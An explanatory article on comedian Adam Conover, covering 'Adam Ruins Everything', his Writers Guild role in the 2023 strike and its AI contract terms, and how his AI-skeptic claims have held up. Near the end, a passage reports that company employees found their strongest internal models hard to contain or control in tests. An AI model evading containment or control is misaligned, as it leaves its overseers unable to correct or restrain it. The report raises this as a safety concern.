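# Adam Conover: from sketch comedy to critic of the AI industry

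## Who is Adam Conover, and how did correcting people become his comedy?

Adam Conover is an American comedian, writer and television host who made his name with "Adam Ruins Everything", a truTV comedy series in which he corrected common misconceptions. He has a degree in philosophy. Since 2021 he has sat on the board of the Writers Guild of America West (WGA West), a union of film and television writers. He often criticizes the AI industry on his podcast "Factually!" and his YouTube channel, to an audience he first built by explaining subjects such as diamond rings, car dealerships, the National Weather Service and billionaires' charities.

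Arguments about AI, including Conover's, use a few common terms. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. AI hype means exaggerated claims about what AI products do, made to attract investors, customers or press. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. "AI doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

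### From philosophy to sketch comedy

Conover comes from a family of scientists. His father studies marine life, his mother studies plants, and his sister has a doctorate in physics. He told emmy magazine, in *Splitting the Adam* (2017), that he was "the dropout who only got a bachelor's". He earned that degree at Bard College in New York State in 2004. He had wanted to work with ideas as academics do, and according to the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2017), he realized that a comedian could talk about them in the same way.

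At Bard he had joined a sketch group, Olde English, alongside Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who later created the animated series "BoJack Horseman". The group continued after college, playing the HBO comedy festival in Aspen in 2007 and releasing a feature film, "The Exquisite Corpse Project", in 2012, according to The Comic's *Episode #314*. That year Conover started working for CollegeHumor, a comedy website and YouTube channel, where his parody "Mitt Romney Style" drew more than 64 million views.

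His colleagues there secretly kept a blog of opinions they had overheard from him, on subjects such as low-fat cream cheese and the treadmills in running-shoe stores, and eventually gave it to him with a cake that had his face on it. In Pacific Standard's 2018 profile, *Saving Critical Thinking, One Joke at a Time*, his boss, Sam Reich, remembered him as someone who would see you eating granola and tell you why it was bad for you. Conover took the blog as affectionate teasing and as a clue to what was funny about him.

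### The engagement ring

The first explanation that went over well in Conover's stand-up was about the diamond engagement ring. Around 2003, by his own recollection, he had read Edward Jay Epstein's 1982 Atlantic article "Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?", about how the diamond company De Beers used advertising to create the custom. Years later he tried the story in his act and saw people lean forward. He recalled on the radio program "Bullseye" (Maximum Fun transcript, 2022) that some people asked him afterwards whether it was true, and others looked it up and came to his next show to tell him that it was.

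CollegeHumor expected two sketches a week from Conover, so he turned the bit into a sketch. He had written pieces before in which someone explains something to the camera, but none had got past the table read, where the writers hear a script aloud. He agreed with his colleagues that those pieces were preachy, and this time he wrote their complaint into the script. In the sketch, his colleagues Emily Axford and Brian Murphy, a couple in real life, are getting engaged on a beach when Conover turns up uninvited and starts telling them about De Beers, and they tell him he is being annoying.

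CollegeHumor posted the video on February 14, 2014, and it spread well beyond the site's usual viewers. The whole series followed the formula he had invented to get past a room of comedy writers, in which he explains things and the people he explains them to take him down a peg.

### How a segment works

A television segment starts with an ordinary person, such as a father with his child on a suburban lawn, saying something that most viewers also believe. Conover appears from nowhere in a suit with a pocket square and cheerfully tells them it is wrong. He turns to the camera and explains where the belief came from, while actors or cartoon figures play out the history around him. A scholar or journalist who has studied the subject also appears. Conover's sources are shown on screen with their authors and dates as he makes his claims, and truTV put the full lists on its website. By the end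 of the third act the person he is correcting is demoralized, and in the last act Conover offers something useful to do with the knowledge.

The first episode, "Adam Ruins Giving", which truTV broadcast on September 29, 2015, took the ring through these steps. The belief is that a proposal calls for a diamond. Philip, in *Adam Conover on How to Get Smarter ... Without Ruining Everything*, writes that the custom is less than a hundred years old and began as an advertising ploy. The company selling the diamonds profits. Epstein, whose article had given Conover the joke, appeared as one of the episode's two experts to vouch for it. Philip cautions that a suitor who knows the whole history and skips the ring still looks cheap, and may have trouble persuading their partner.

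The history of who profits is the step that matters most to Conover. In the Maximum Fun interview, he described his favorite plot, in which people grow up thinking the world is arranged as it is for good reason, then learn that somebody arranged it for their own benefit and lied about it. He called this "my version of Joseph Campbell", after the scholar who argued that the world's myths share a single plot, and said he could tell it all day. The plot fits De Beers well, but it includes a villain, and a writer who likes it that much may find one where the causes were duller. Conover told Awards Focus that the show was originally "a bit glib", with him often announcing how things were, and that the staff worked more complexity into the later stories.

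Conover replaced ironic jokes in his scripts with plain versions so that nobody would misread them. Danna Young, a communication scholar at the University of Delaware, thought this wise. She told Pacific Standard that exaggeration is easier to follow than irony because the speaker still says what he means, only more strongly. By contrast, "The Colbert Report" relied on irony, with Stephen Colbert playing a pompous conservative pundit. Researchers at Ohio State University found that conservative viewers also enjoyed the program and did not see the character as mockery.

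It is harder to tell whether the show changed anyone's mind. Pacific Standard cites an experiment by Emily Moyer-Gusé and Robin Nabi, who showed hundreds of undergraduates one of two programs about teenage pregnancy and found that viewers who identified with characters in a story argued back less. That supports putting an irritated stand-in for the viewer on screen. But the experiment used other programs, and Young said that researchers had been looking for persuasion effects in the media since the 1930s with little success. She had more confidence in a smaller effect called priming, in which a program puts a subject at the top of people's minds, so that they notice it and use it in later judgments.

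### The character

The Adam of the show is a know-it-all with few friends who cannot stop himself. Conover based him on his own childhood and teenage years, when, he said, people were always yelling at him for explaining things at too much length. He told emmy magazine that he had often driven people away with facts they didn't want to hear, and called his younger self "the annoying dude at the party". The character gave the writers a joke whenever they needed one. It also protected Conover, who told Maximum Fun, "I'm making fun of myself before you can."

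Conover traced his urge to correct people back to Zillions, a children's version of Consumer Reports. One reader wrote to ask why it was always a boy who shouted "I win!" at the end of board-game commercials. As Conover remembered it, the staff went through about 50 ads, found that the reader was right about 80 percent of them, and called it unfair. He was about eight at the time, and he realized only after making his own show that he had made something similar.

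For the same reason, he avoided subjects on which viewers already had their arguments ready. He ruled out religion, and he ruled out guns until the fourth year, when he felt the writers could make an episode that anyone in the country would find challenging and still enjoy.

### Errors and corrections

Conover turned corrections of his own show into episodes. In "Emily Ruins Adam", from August 2017, Axford takes over as host, attacks the idea that IQ tests measure intelligence, and goes through errors the show had made. She also explains the backfire effect, in which some people hold a belief more firmly after someone disproves it. The episode's source list, truTV's *Emily Ruins Adam*, covers even the jokes, and cites a 2007 medical paper on Napoleon's stomach cancer for the line that he wasn't especially short. In the corrections segment, Conover says, "Humans sometimes make mistakes." *'Adam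 Ruins Everything' Admits A Hard Truth* (Puchko, 2017) praised the segment as unusually frank.

The best-documented case is about electric cars. In "Adam Ruins Going Green", from December 2016, Conover argued that trading in an efficient car that still runs for a new electric one can increase a driver's carbon footprint. Sean O'Kane, a writer at The Verge, objected to the evidence. Conover had cited a 2013 Slate article, but O'Kane said it was mostly about how hard it is to tell whether an electric car is clean, and explained that the answer depends on how local power plants make electricity. Conover and one of his researchers, Peter Miller, wrote in reply that O'Kane had confirmed nearly all their main points and was disputing others they had never made.

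In the corrections segment, Conover stood by his facts but conceded a problem with how he had presented them. The Mary Sue's *Adam Ruins Everything Correction Segment Shows Being Proven Wrong Is Great* quotes him as saying that if so many viewers had misread the argument, "we should have done a better job explaining it". This was a real concession, but a narrower one than O'Kane wanted. O'Kane had complained about what the cited article said, which viewers couldn't check from the name and date on screen without reading the article. The German chemist and science journalist Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim made a similar complaint about a segment on animal testing, saying that it made misleading claims about scientists and misquoted its sources.

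Others valued the show as a teaching tool. Jadrian Wooten and James Tierney, two economists at Pennsylvania State University, wrote a paper on how to use its segments in introductory courses. Scientific American's *Adam Ruins Everything Shows Us the Right Way to Be Wrong* (2019) concluded from the corrections that anyone who corrects others should let people see them being corrected too. The last episode, "Adam Ruins Himself", went further by addressing the show's biases and advertisers' influence on its content.

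That episode aired on October 1, 2019. truTV broadcast 64 regular episodes over three seasons, plus an hour-long live-audience special on the 2016 election, so sources give the total as either 64 or 65. Conover used the higher figure in *Introducing The G Word (and some Adam Ruins Everything news)* (2020), where he confirmed that the show was over and wrote that it had been time for a new challenge. In 2022 he gave a less cheerful account, saying that the show was canceled in late 2019 amid cost-cutting at truTV, after the telephone company AT&T bought the channel's parent. The audience had also shrunk, from about 523,000 American viewers for the premiere to 177,000 for the finale.

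### A podcast, and a show about the government

By then he also had a podcast, "Factually!", in which he interviews scholars, journalists and other experts at length. It began on May 29, 2019, on the podcast network Earwolf, and grew out of a companion podcast to the television show that he had started in 2016. Conover (2019) announced it that May, with eight television episodes still to air, although The A.V. Club's *Adam Conover on the myth of good billionaires* places its start after the show's cancellation. The first guest was Adam Winkler, a law professor, who discussed the history of the Second Amendment. The podcast covers a wide range of topics, and Apple's current listing puts "the rise of AI" first among them.

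"The G Word", whose title stands for "government", came out on Netflix on May 19, 2022, with six episodes on food, weather, money, the future, disease and change. Conover (2022) says in *The G Word Trailer is Here!* that it took three years to research, write and film. He made it with Higher Ground, Barack and Michelle Obama's production company, and used "The Fifth Risk", Michael Lewis's book about what federal departments do, as his starting point.

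"The G Word" kept the old show's quick cuts and sketches but dropped the character. Conover told Maximum Fun that a comic device becomes confining once it has to produce every joke, and that viewers by then mostly wanted the information. He compared himself to Colbert, who gave up his pundit character to host a talk show as himself. In the new show, Conover says what he is curious about and what makes him angry, then goes to see for himself. He visited a Cargill beef plant, where his camera crew was the first in decades, and the small room from which about ten members of the Space Force run the GPS satellites.

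On "Adam Ruins Everything," Conover usually argued that something people trusted was a racket, but in this show he often argued that something people ignored worked well. The National Weather Service flies planes into hurricanes to track them, and Conover plainly admired the people who do it. He criticized AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, which he said wants to make the public pay again for forecasts that taxes already paid for. He treated GPS the same way. He had assumed that a group of technology companies put up the satellites, and was annoyed when one of his researchers told him the government had, because those companies had taken the credit for public work. He was just as critical of the government's motives, since the military built GPS to guide missiles and soldiers.

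Some critics doubted that a former president's company could make a fair show about the government. Sonia Rao of The Washington Post found the show's account of what government needs to serve people "somewhat disingenuous", and the libertarian commentator John Stossel called the show propaganda for big government. Conover did press Obama in the final episode. When Obama defended making things 10 percent better, Conover replied that 10 percent was not enough for climate change and reminded him that he hadn't campaigned on 10 percent.

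### YouTube and stand-up

His next large audience came from his first video essay, which he made without a schedule or a plan to earn money from it. Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, had been widely praised for giving the company away. Conover suspected that Chouinard was using a charity to avoid tax and keep control, as other billionaires had, and found one or two journalists who had written critically about the gift. While hosting an event in Bentonville, Arkansas, the home of Walmart, he also filmed there to show how a rich family's gifts can shape a town's opinion of the family. He told The A.V. Club that his channel, which had almost nothing on it, gained half a million subscribers in a week.

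He now treats YouTube as the place where talk and political comedy happen. He said he could reach as many viewers there as the late-night shows do, though he resents having far less money to hire people. A video has to suit the recommendation algorithm, but he thought this was no different from having to suit cable television. He said the podcast "can never be canceled."

He also returned to stand-up, which he describes on his home page as his first love. His special "Unmedicated" came out in 2024. He paid for and directed another, "Big Divorce Energy", and released it free on YouTube in October 2026. When Fuster interviewed him about it for *Adam Conover Talks His Self-Released Stand-Up Special* (2026), he had recently joined protests against a Hollywood merger and was gloomy about the business. *Adam Conover*, from the interview podcast Nobody's Ever Asked Me That (2026), describes him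 as trying to break with his old self in the special, without entirely succeeding.

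## What did he do in the Writers Guild, and how did AI become part of it?

In 2020, while planning "The G Word", his Netflix series about the government, Conover learned how little protection writers like him had. He was both a writer and an executive producer on the show, so he sat with the employers as they worked out how many writers to hire. He told Jacobin's *Adam Pickets Everything* (2023) that one producer presented it as good news that Netflix shows had no minimum pay for writers and that "we could hire and fire them by the day if we wanted". The other executive producers thought this was wonderful, but Conover said his blood ran cold.

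His union's contract protected comedy/variety writers, who work on talk, sketch and similar shows, on television but not on streaming services such as Netflix. On television, they had a minimum weekly wage and worked in 13-week blocks. Residuals, the payments for later use of a show, also rose with the size of the staff, because everyone in comedy works on every script and each new writer would otherwise shrink the others' share. In a September 2023 interview with TheWrap, *Adam Conover Remembers When WGA Negotiations Kicked Into Gear*, Conover said that he had also lost out on both of his own shows. He said the companies had paid him only a producer's fee during post-production, so he missed pension and health coverage, and he hadn't known to ask for a writer's rate.

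### The union and his offices

The Writers Guild of America West (WGAW) dates from 1933. It represents film, television, radio and internet writers, according to its *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2023 Officers and Board of Directors* (2023). It bargains together with its eastern counterpart as the WGA. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the studios and streaming companies as a group. The contract between the WGA and the AMPTP, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets writers' minimum pay and working conditions.

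Conover narrowly won a seat on the WGA West's board in 2021, finishing eighth of 18 candidates for eight full-term seats with 1,379 votes (WGAW, 2021). In 2023, the year of the strike, he came first of 20 with 2,667. Members re-elected him again in September 2025, when he finished fifth of 17 candidates for eight seats with 1,586 votes, according to WGAW's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2025 Officers and Board of Directors* (2025). Turnout varied widely between these elections, so the totals exaggerate the changes in his support. About 46 percent of voters chose him in 2021, 70 percent in 2023 and 62 percent in 2025.

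The WGA also appointed him to the 24-member committee that negotiated the 2023 contract, alongside better-known television writers such as David Simon and Mike Schur. He soon became one of the union's main public voices. On April 18, 2023, the day after members authorized a strike with 97.85 percent in favor, he explained the dispute on the radio in WNYC's *Adam Conover Explains How Streaming Impacts TV Writers* (2023), which introduced him as a "professional explainer".

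### The AI demand

AI was a small part of what the guild wanted. Its main concerns were streaming residuals and the writers' room, the staff who develop a series together, which it accused companies of shrinking. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few months before the talks, and the guild added a proposal on AI. Under the proposal, which the WGA (2023) set out in a chart on May 1, AI couldn't write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar writing. Companies also couldn't use AI output as source material or train AI on work that the contract covered.

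The studios rejected all of it and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology. That May, Conover said on "The Town", a podcast from The Ringer, that the guild was surprised. The negotiators had thought of the proposal as a precaution, he said, and expected the companies to agree easily, since the technology was "completely incapable" of producing a script ready to film. He also thought doubts about copyright made it an easy concession, because a studio wouldn't spend tens of millions of dollars filming a script it might not own. He told the host, Matt Belloni, that the companies had instead "refused to even discuss it", which he called "a red alert for writers".

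The studios gave a milder account. In *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), published three days into May's breakdown, AMPTP said that AI raised hard creative and legal questions and needed much more discussion. It added that the existing contract already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of writing from its definition of a writer, so AI-generated material couldn't get a writing credit. The studios had a point about credit, but the definition didn't settle what a company would owe a person it hired to fix an AI's script, and an annual meeting wouldn't have either. Conover exaggerated when he said the studios refused to discuss AI, although they did refuse to bargain over any rule about it. According to Fortune (2023), they wanted to wait until the next contract, in 2026.

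The same chart covered the subject of the conversation that had alarmed him at Netflix. The studios now offered a weekly minimum, which they called unprecedented, for comedy/variety writers on expensive streaming shows. They offered no 13-week guarantee, and companies could still employ writers by the day. Conover told Belloni that the companies were turning a career into a gig job, as had already happened to friends of his in journalism. Overall, the guild valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at about $86 million.

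### The strike and the four terms

The writers' strike began on May 2, 2023, and lasted 148 days. Conover was constantly on the picket lines and on social media. In August the companies made a counteroffer that the WGA (2023) described to its members as "neither nothing, nor nearly enough". By then the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was also on strike, and members of the Teamsters and IATSE, which represent drivers and film crews, had helped shut down productions by refusing to cross the picket lines. When the companies began to bargain seriously in September, the two sides finished negotiating in four or five days.

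Conover told TheWrap that AI wouldn't have become such a powerful issue if the studios had bargained over it at the start. Because they refused, he said, members became "obsessed with this topic", and the negotiators could tell the companies that no contract would pass without strong protection. He had an obvious interest in describing a long strike as a victory for its leaders, but his account fits the studios' offers, which began with an annual meeting and ended with four enforceable terms.

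In its summary of the contract, the WGA (2023) lists them as follows:

- AI can't write or rewrite literary material, and companies can't use AI-generated material to reduce a writer's credit or rights.
- A writer can use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require it.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI or includes AI-generated material.
- The guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or other law prohibits companies from exploiting writers' work to train AI.

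If a studio gives a writer a screenplay that ChatGPT produced and asks for a rewrite, the disclosure rule requires the studio to tell the writer where the screenplay came from. The studio must also pay at least the minimum for a new screenplay, because the AI draft doesn't count as "assigned material", the existing text that would otherwise make the job a cheaper rewrite. The draft also doesn't count as source material, as a novel would, so the writer gets credit as the screenplay's first writer. The writer can still qualify for "separated rights", such as sequel payments, which the contract leaves to the author of an original story. The studio can't require the writer to use ChatGPT for the new version, but if the writer chooses to and the studio agrees, the result counts as the writer's own work, as Vice's *The Hollywood Writers’ Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* explains.

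WGAW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells members that the protection on pay and credit covers only AI material that nobody has previously published or exploited. The contract also doesn't ban AI scripts. Conover told TheWrap that the terms "specifically prevent companies from using AI to write scripts", but that is too strong, since the agreement includes an example of a studio handing a writer an AI-written script. The guild won a rule that removes most of the financial reason for doing so.

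The guild had proposed a ban on AI training but settled for the right to argue later that the practice was already illegal. Fortune pointed out that the contract doesn't prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own. Both sides reserved their rights while the courts worked out the law. Conover said that this was the last point the lawyers argued over and that the companies disagreed about it among themselves. He was happy with the result because the companies "do not have a blanket right to train", though writers had no right to stop them either.

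He had more success with the day rate. Comedy/variety writers on streaming shows now get weekly minimums if the budget is at least $600,000 for a half-hour or $1.15 million for an hour, and a series of 13 programs comes with a 13-week guarantee. These rules don't cover cheaper weekly shows. Conover was also disappointed that the guild hadn't improved comedy/variety streaming residuals, which he called the worst in the contract.

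### If AI was useless, why fight it?

Critics noticed a tension between the strike and "A.I. is B.S.", Conover's video attacking the industry's claims. If AI was as useless for writing as he said, there seemed little reason to spend months restricting it. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) argued instead that AI was too useful to restrict. Its writer said that the free version of ChatGPT could reduce weeks or months of work on a pitch to three minutes, leaving more time for writing the scenes.

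In the first days of the strike, Conover told TechCrunch (2023) that he was worried companies would use AI, a fairly poor tool, to undermine writers' working conditions. He wasn't worried about the technology itself, and he thought the argument over it was a distraction from residuals and staffing. The interview also appears as TRPlane's *AI cannot replace human writers*. In the same article, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said studios could gain by overstating what ChatGPT could do, because this would weaken writers in negotiations. He wasn't sure how many people at the companies believed such claims themselves.

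This answers the charge of contradiction. Studios often have scripts rewritten many times, as Fortune (2023) noted, and a rewrite pays less than a first draft. A studio could therefore have saved money by calling an AI's output the first draft, however bad it was. If the draft was bad, the writer would have had to do nearly all the work of a new screenplay for the pay of a rewrite. Fortune also reported that two stars of the sitcom "MASH" had read out a new scene by ChatGPT, which was not terrible but not very funny.

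Conover's point about copyright makes the threat look smaller, though. If studios wouldn't film a script they might not own, they had less reason to start with an AI draft. The contract required the studios to meet the guild about their use of AI, and in 2025 the guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met every major studio and seen no evidence of AI-generated scripts or of writers being assigned to work on them. This doesn't settle how serious the threat was, because the new rule may have removed the incentive, or the studios may never have meant to use AI scripts. The guild also depends partly on the companies to tell it what they are doing.

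Yedoye Travis, another comedian in the TechCrunch article, raised a problem that the four terms barely address. Travis thought AI could be useful in a writers' room, since editing a script is easier than writing one, but feared that studios would respond by demanding more work in less time. A studio can't make a writer use AI, but if it gets used to the pace of writers who choose to, it could expect the same pace from everyone else.

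Conover's argument also depends on studios still needing a person to finish the script. He told TechCrunch that they would, because a writer's job includes things like rewriting a scene when the set decorators can't build a prop. But the AI terms only cover what a studio owes a writer it hires, and don't require it to hire one. The same contract's staffing rules, which apply to television but not film, give writers more protection if AI tools work well. They require at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to 12, and six for 13 or more, unless one writer is hired to write every episode.

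### The 2026 agreement

Conover wasn't on the committee that negotiated the next contract. The WGA (2025) named the committee's 23 members that November, two months after his re-election to the board, and left out most of the 2023 committee as well. The guild and the studios reached a deal without a strike. On April 24, 2026, the WGA (2026) announced that members had ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456, or just over 90 percent. About 4,700 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with roughly 9,000 in 2023, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026). The studios had wanted a five-year contract, but this one runs for four years instead of the usual three, until May 1, 2030.

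This time the guild's priority was its health fund, which was short of money because there were fewer jobs and medical costs had risen sharply. The WGA (2026) estimates that the companies will put in $280 million of new money over the four years. Comedy/variety writers also got a slightly larger raise than most in the first year.

The agreement keeps the 2023 AI terms and adds one about training. The full text (WGA, 2026) requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside developer a license to train AI on writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, including "remuneration, if any". Writers are not guaranteed a share of the money and cannot block the sale. The rule applies only to commercial systems open to the public, so a studio can train its own private system without notifying the guild. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild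 is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI and judged that licensing scripts would become only slightly more onerous.

The guild has pursued its remaining demands on AI training outside its contract with the studios. This is difficult because the studios usually own the copyright in the scripts. In December 2024, the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios, urging them to act against AI developers. In October 2026, it joined two briefs supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

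Conover played a much smaller public role in the 2026 agreement than in the strike. When the guild announced the vote, its president, Michele Mulroney, thanked the negotiating committee, the staff and the board. Conover was on the board, but the announcement didn't mention him by name.

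## How did he come to cover AI, and how have his claims held up?

Conover had been questioning the AI industry for almost a year when the writers' strike began. On June 21, 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he interviewed the linguist Emily Bender on "Factually!". Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence". According to Earwolf's *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* (2022), she explained why people should resist being impressed by technology companies' promises about AI, and how believing the fantasy could be worse than the reality.

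In spring 2023, Conover addressed AI himself in "A.I. is B.S.", a 25-minute video essay on his YouTube channel. The video is the best guide to his own views, because his guests make many of the arguments on the podcast.

Bender came back on April 26, 2023, six days before the strike, with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Factually!'s *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru* (2023) introduces them through the paper they wrote together, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". A stochastic parrot is their name for a language model that strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was the guest in July. Factually!'s *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I. with Gary Marcus* criticizes companies for talking about regulating themselves against long-term risks while overlooking misinformation, biased algorithms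 and scams, though Marcus was there to discuss the long-term risks as well.

In 2024 Conover turned to the industry's finances with Ed Zitron, a journalist and critic of technology companies. Factually!'s *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron* lists ChatGPT's running costs, bad advice from Google's AI, and a study predicting that companies would soon run out of new training data. According to No Film School's *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst in Hollywood?*, Conover said that language models might not improve much more without new data, that Google and Facebook had little to show for their spending, and that the bubble would burst soon. The article also says Zitron argued that the industry put growth before its products, though he was hopeful about younger developers.

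Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came on the show that October to discuss their book "AI Snake Oil". Zitron returned in February 2025 for "The AI Hoax is Destroying America", and in May the journalist Karen Hao discussed AI companies whose leaders think they are inventing a god, according to Headgum's *Factually! with Adam Conover*. Conover was a guest on Zitron's podcast, "Better Offline", in January 2026, according to Apple's list of his podcast appearances. The panel, at the consumer electronics show CES, talked about slow laundry robots and asked "who cares?" of every booth.

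Conover chose guests who knew the subject, but most of them already shared his doubts. A regular listener would have heard the case against the industry many times, and much less often heard from anyone who thought the technology was improving quickly.

### "AI" as a marketing term

Harrison Dupré, in *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave*, quotes Conover as saying in the video that AI is a real field of computer science and has made "major strides". He objected to "the marketing term AI", which he said companies were using to sell "barely functional products" and raise their share prices. He argued that being profitable isn't enough for a technology company, because investors want to hear that it will take over a whole industry.

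Tesla was his main example. Jalopnik's *Adam Conover Reminds Us That Self-Driving Car Tech Probably Isn't Going Anywhere* recounts his evidence about Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Federal agencies were investigating it, a Tesla engineer had admitted that the company staged its self-driving videos, and Conover said that ten people had died using the system in 2022. He acknowledged that some of the technology was useful. GeekTyrant's *Adam Conover Talks About Problems with A.I. in New Video* mentions collision detection in cars and adaptable video game characters.

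This is good evidence that Tesla misled its customers, but weaker evidence about self-driving cars in general. Conover dismissed those as a science-fiction fantasy, according to ChatTube's automatic summary of the video. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had already been carrying passengers around Phoenix without a driver since 2020.

Narayanan and Kapoor later gave him more examples of false labeling in the Factually! episode *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, including products that companies call AI when they aren't, and others where low-paid people secretly do the work. Conover was right about the practice, and companies still have the same reasons for it. But his distinction between the real science and the marketing term has become much less useful. In 2026 the leading companies sell chatbots and coding agents that are among the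 field's main achievements, so a skeptic can't dismiss the products while accepting the science.

### Elaborate autocomplete

Conover also argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT are glorified autocomplete. Harrison Dupré, who liked the video, called this a sweeping conclusion that not everyone would accept. The argument is that a language model learns its predictions from both reliable and unreliable text, and nothing in that process requires its answers to be true. A chatbot can therefore sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

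*AI is BS*, an anonymous viewer's summary from Toph's Notes, records several of Conover's examples. ChatGPT gave out false information about products and people. Conover used New York Times reporter Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot to show how easily people mistake fluent text for evidence of a mind. He also said an amateur Go player's win over a top AI system, using an unorthodox strategy, proved that people can do new things and AI can't. The Go example was a poor choice because, as the Financial Times reported in February 2023, a computer program had found the strategy by probing Go systems for weaknesses, and the player had learned it from the program.

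"Autocomplete" roughly describes how models begin their training, and it explained the errors people were seeing in 2023. Conover also used it to predict what the models could do, and those predictions failed. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon" by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

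Those results also contradict what Conover said in 2024 about models running short of data. Companies found other ways to improve the models, such as rewarding them during training for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. A mathematical result also contradicts the claim that AI can't produce anything new. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

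METR's tasks are mostly software, though, and completing a task half the time is a low standard for many jobs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Comedy is highly open-ended work, so the gap gives some support to what Conover said during the strike about AI and scripts, but not to the idea that the whole technology barely functions.

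### The "tech bro fantasy"

In the video, Conover dismissed AI doomers' fear of superintelligence as "a tech bro fantasy, designed to distract you" from the harm that companies were already doing. He was claiming both that the danger isn't real and that the industry spreads the fear because it profits from it. The second claim resembles a story he often told on "Adam Ruins Everything", in which a common belief turns out to be somebody's sales pitch.

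He had some grounds for suspicion. Harrison Dupré pointed out that people selling AI were saying it might destroy the world as well as change it, which made their product sound powerful. Companies were also neglecting nearer problems. According to GeekTyrant, Conover described how ethicists at Google and Microsoft raised concerns about AI and then lost their jobs. Gebru was one of them, although Google maintained that she had resigned.

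But a belief can be true even if someone gains from it, and in 2026 the marketing explanation fits the facts badly. Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). In internal tests, the companies had found those models hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

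Rumors of a model too powerful to sell may be very good for raising money, as a skeptic could reply. But a company earns nothing from customers on a model it withholds, and an employee who wants training to stop is asking the employer to give up its main business. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which would be a strange way to reassure investors.

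This evidence means that Conover needs an argument about the danger itself, but in the video he mostly argued about motives. His other argument was that chatbots were too crude to become dangerous, and METR's results have weakened it considerably. The employees could still be sincere and mistaken about catastrophe, since trouble controlling a model in a test doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction.

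He also assumed that worrying about future risks draws attention away from present ones, but an interview on his own show suggests otherwise. On December 24, 2025, he spoke to Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI. Their hour-and-a-half conversation evidently covered both kinds of risk. The episode's description begins with wrongful-death lawsuits over users' suicides, then moves on to "the unknown risks" and the question of whether AI can ever really be safe.

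Conover takes other threats to civilization seriously. In January 2026 he interviewed Annie Jacobsen about her book "Nuclear War: A Scenario". According to the episode's description, such a war was more possible than people think. Seven weeks later he brought back Narayanan and Kapoor for a Factually! episode, *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026), which dismisses answers to the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity as "completely hypothetical". Nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence doesn't, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. But Jacobsen's scenario is hypothetical too, and Conover evidently saw the value of thinking it through in advance.

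### Worse products

Conover said in the video that the real risk was that companies would lie about broken technology to get people to use "a worse version of things we already have". He joked that an insurance company's AI billing department would soon deny claims for visits to its AI therapist. He also criticized Microsoft for putting a chatbot into its search engine, and in 2024 he made a similar complaint about Google's changes to search. Unlike a search engine, which leads people to sources they can judge for themselves, a chatbot gives them an answer that may have come from anywhere.

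It is now hard to believe that customers pay for AI only because someone has tricked them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Many AI customers are businesses that can compare the results with what they had before.

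The insurance joke has held up better than the general claim because the insurer buys the AI, but the patient has to deal with it. An insurer could be happy with a system that its patients hate. Better models don't remove this problem, and a more capable claims department might be worse for patients if the insurer wants to pay less.

### Other people's work

Conover's last charge in the video was that companies were making these products by "stealing the work of real people". Toph's Notes gives the example of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which imitates artists the company hadn't paid. As a writer, Conover had a personal interest in the question, and the guild was about to propose its own limits on AI training.

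The courts have partly supported him. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. "Stealing" is a reasonable word for downloading pirated books. But the settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, while Conover objected more broadly to companies building products from people's work without paying them, even if the companies had bought a copy.

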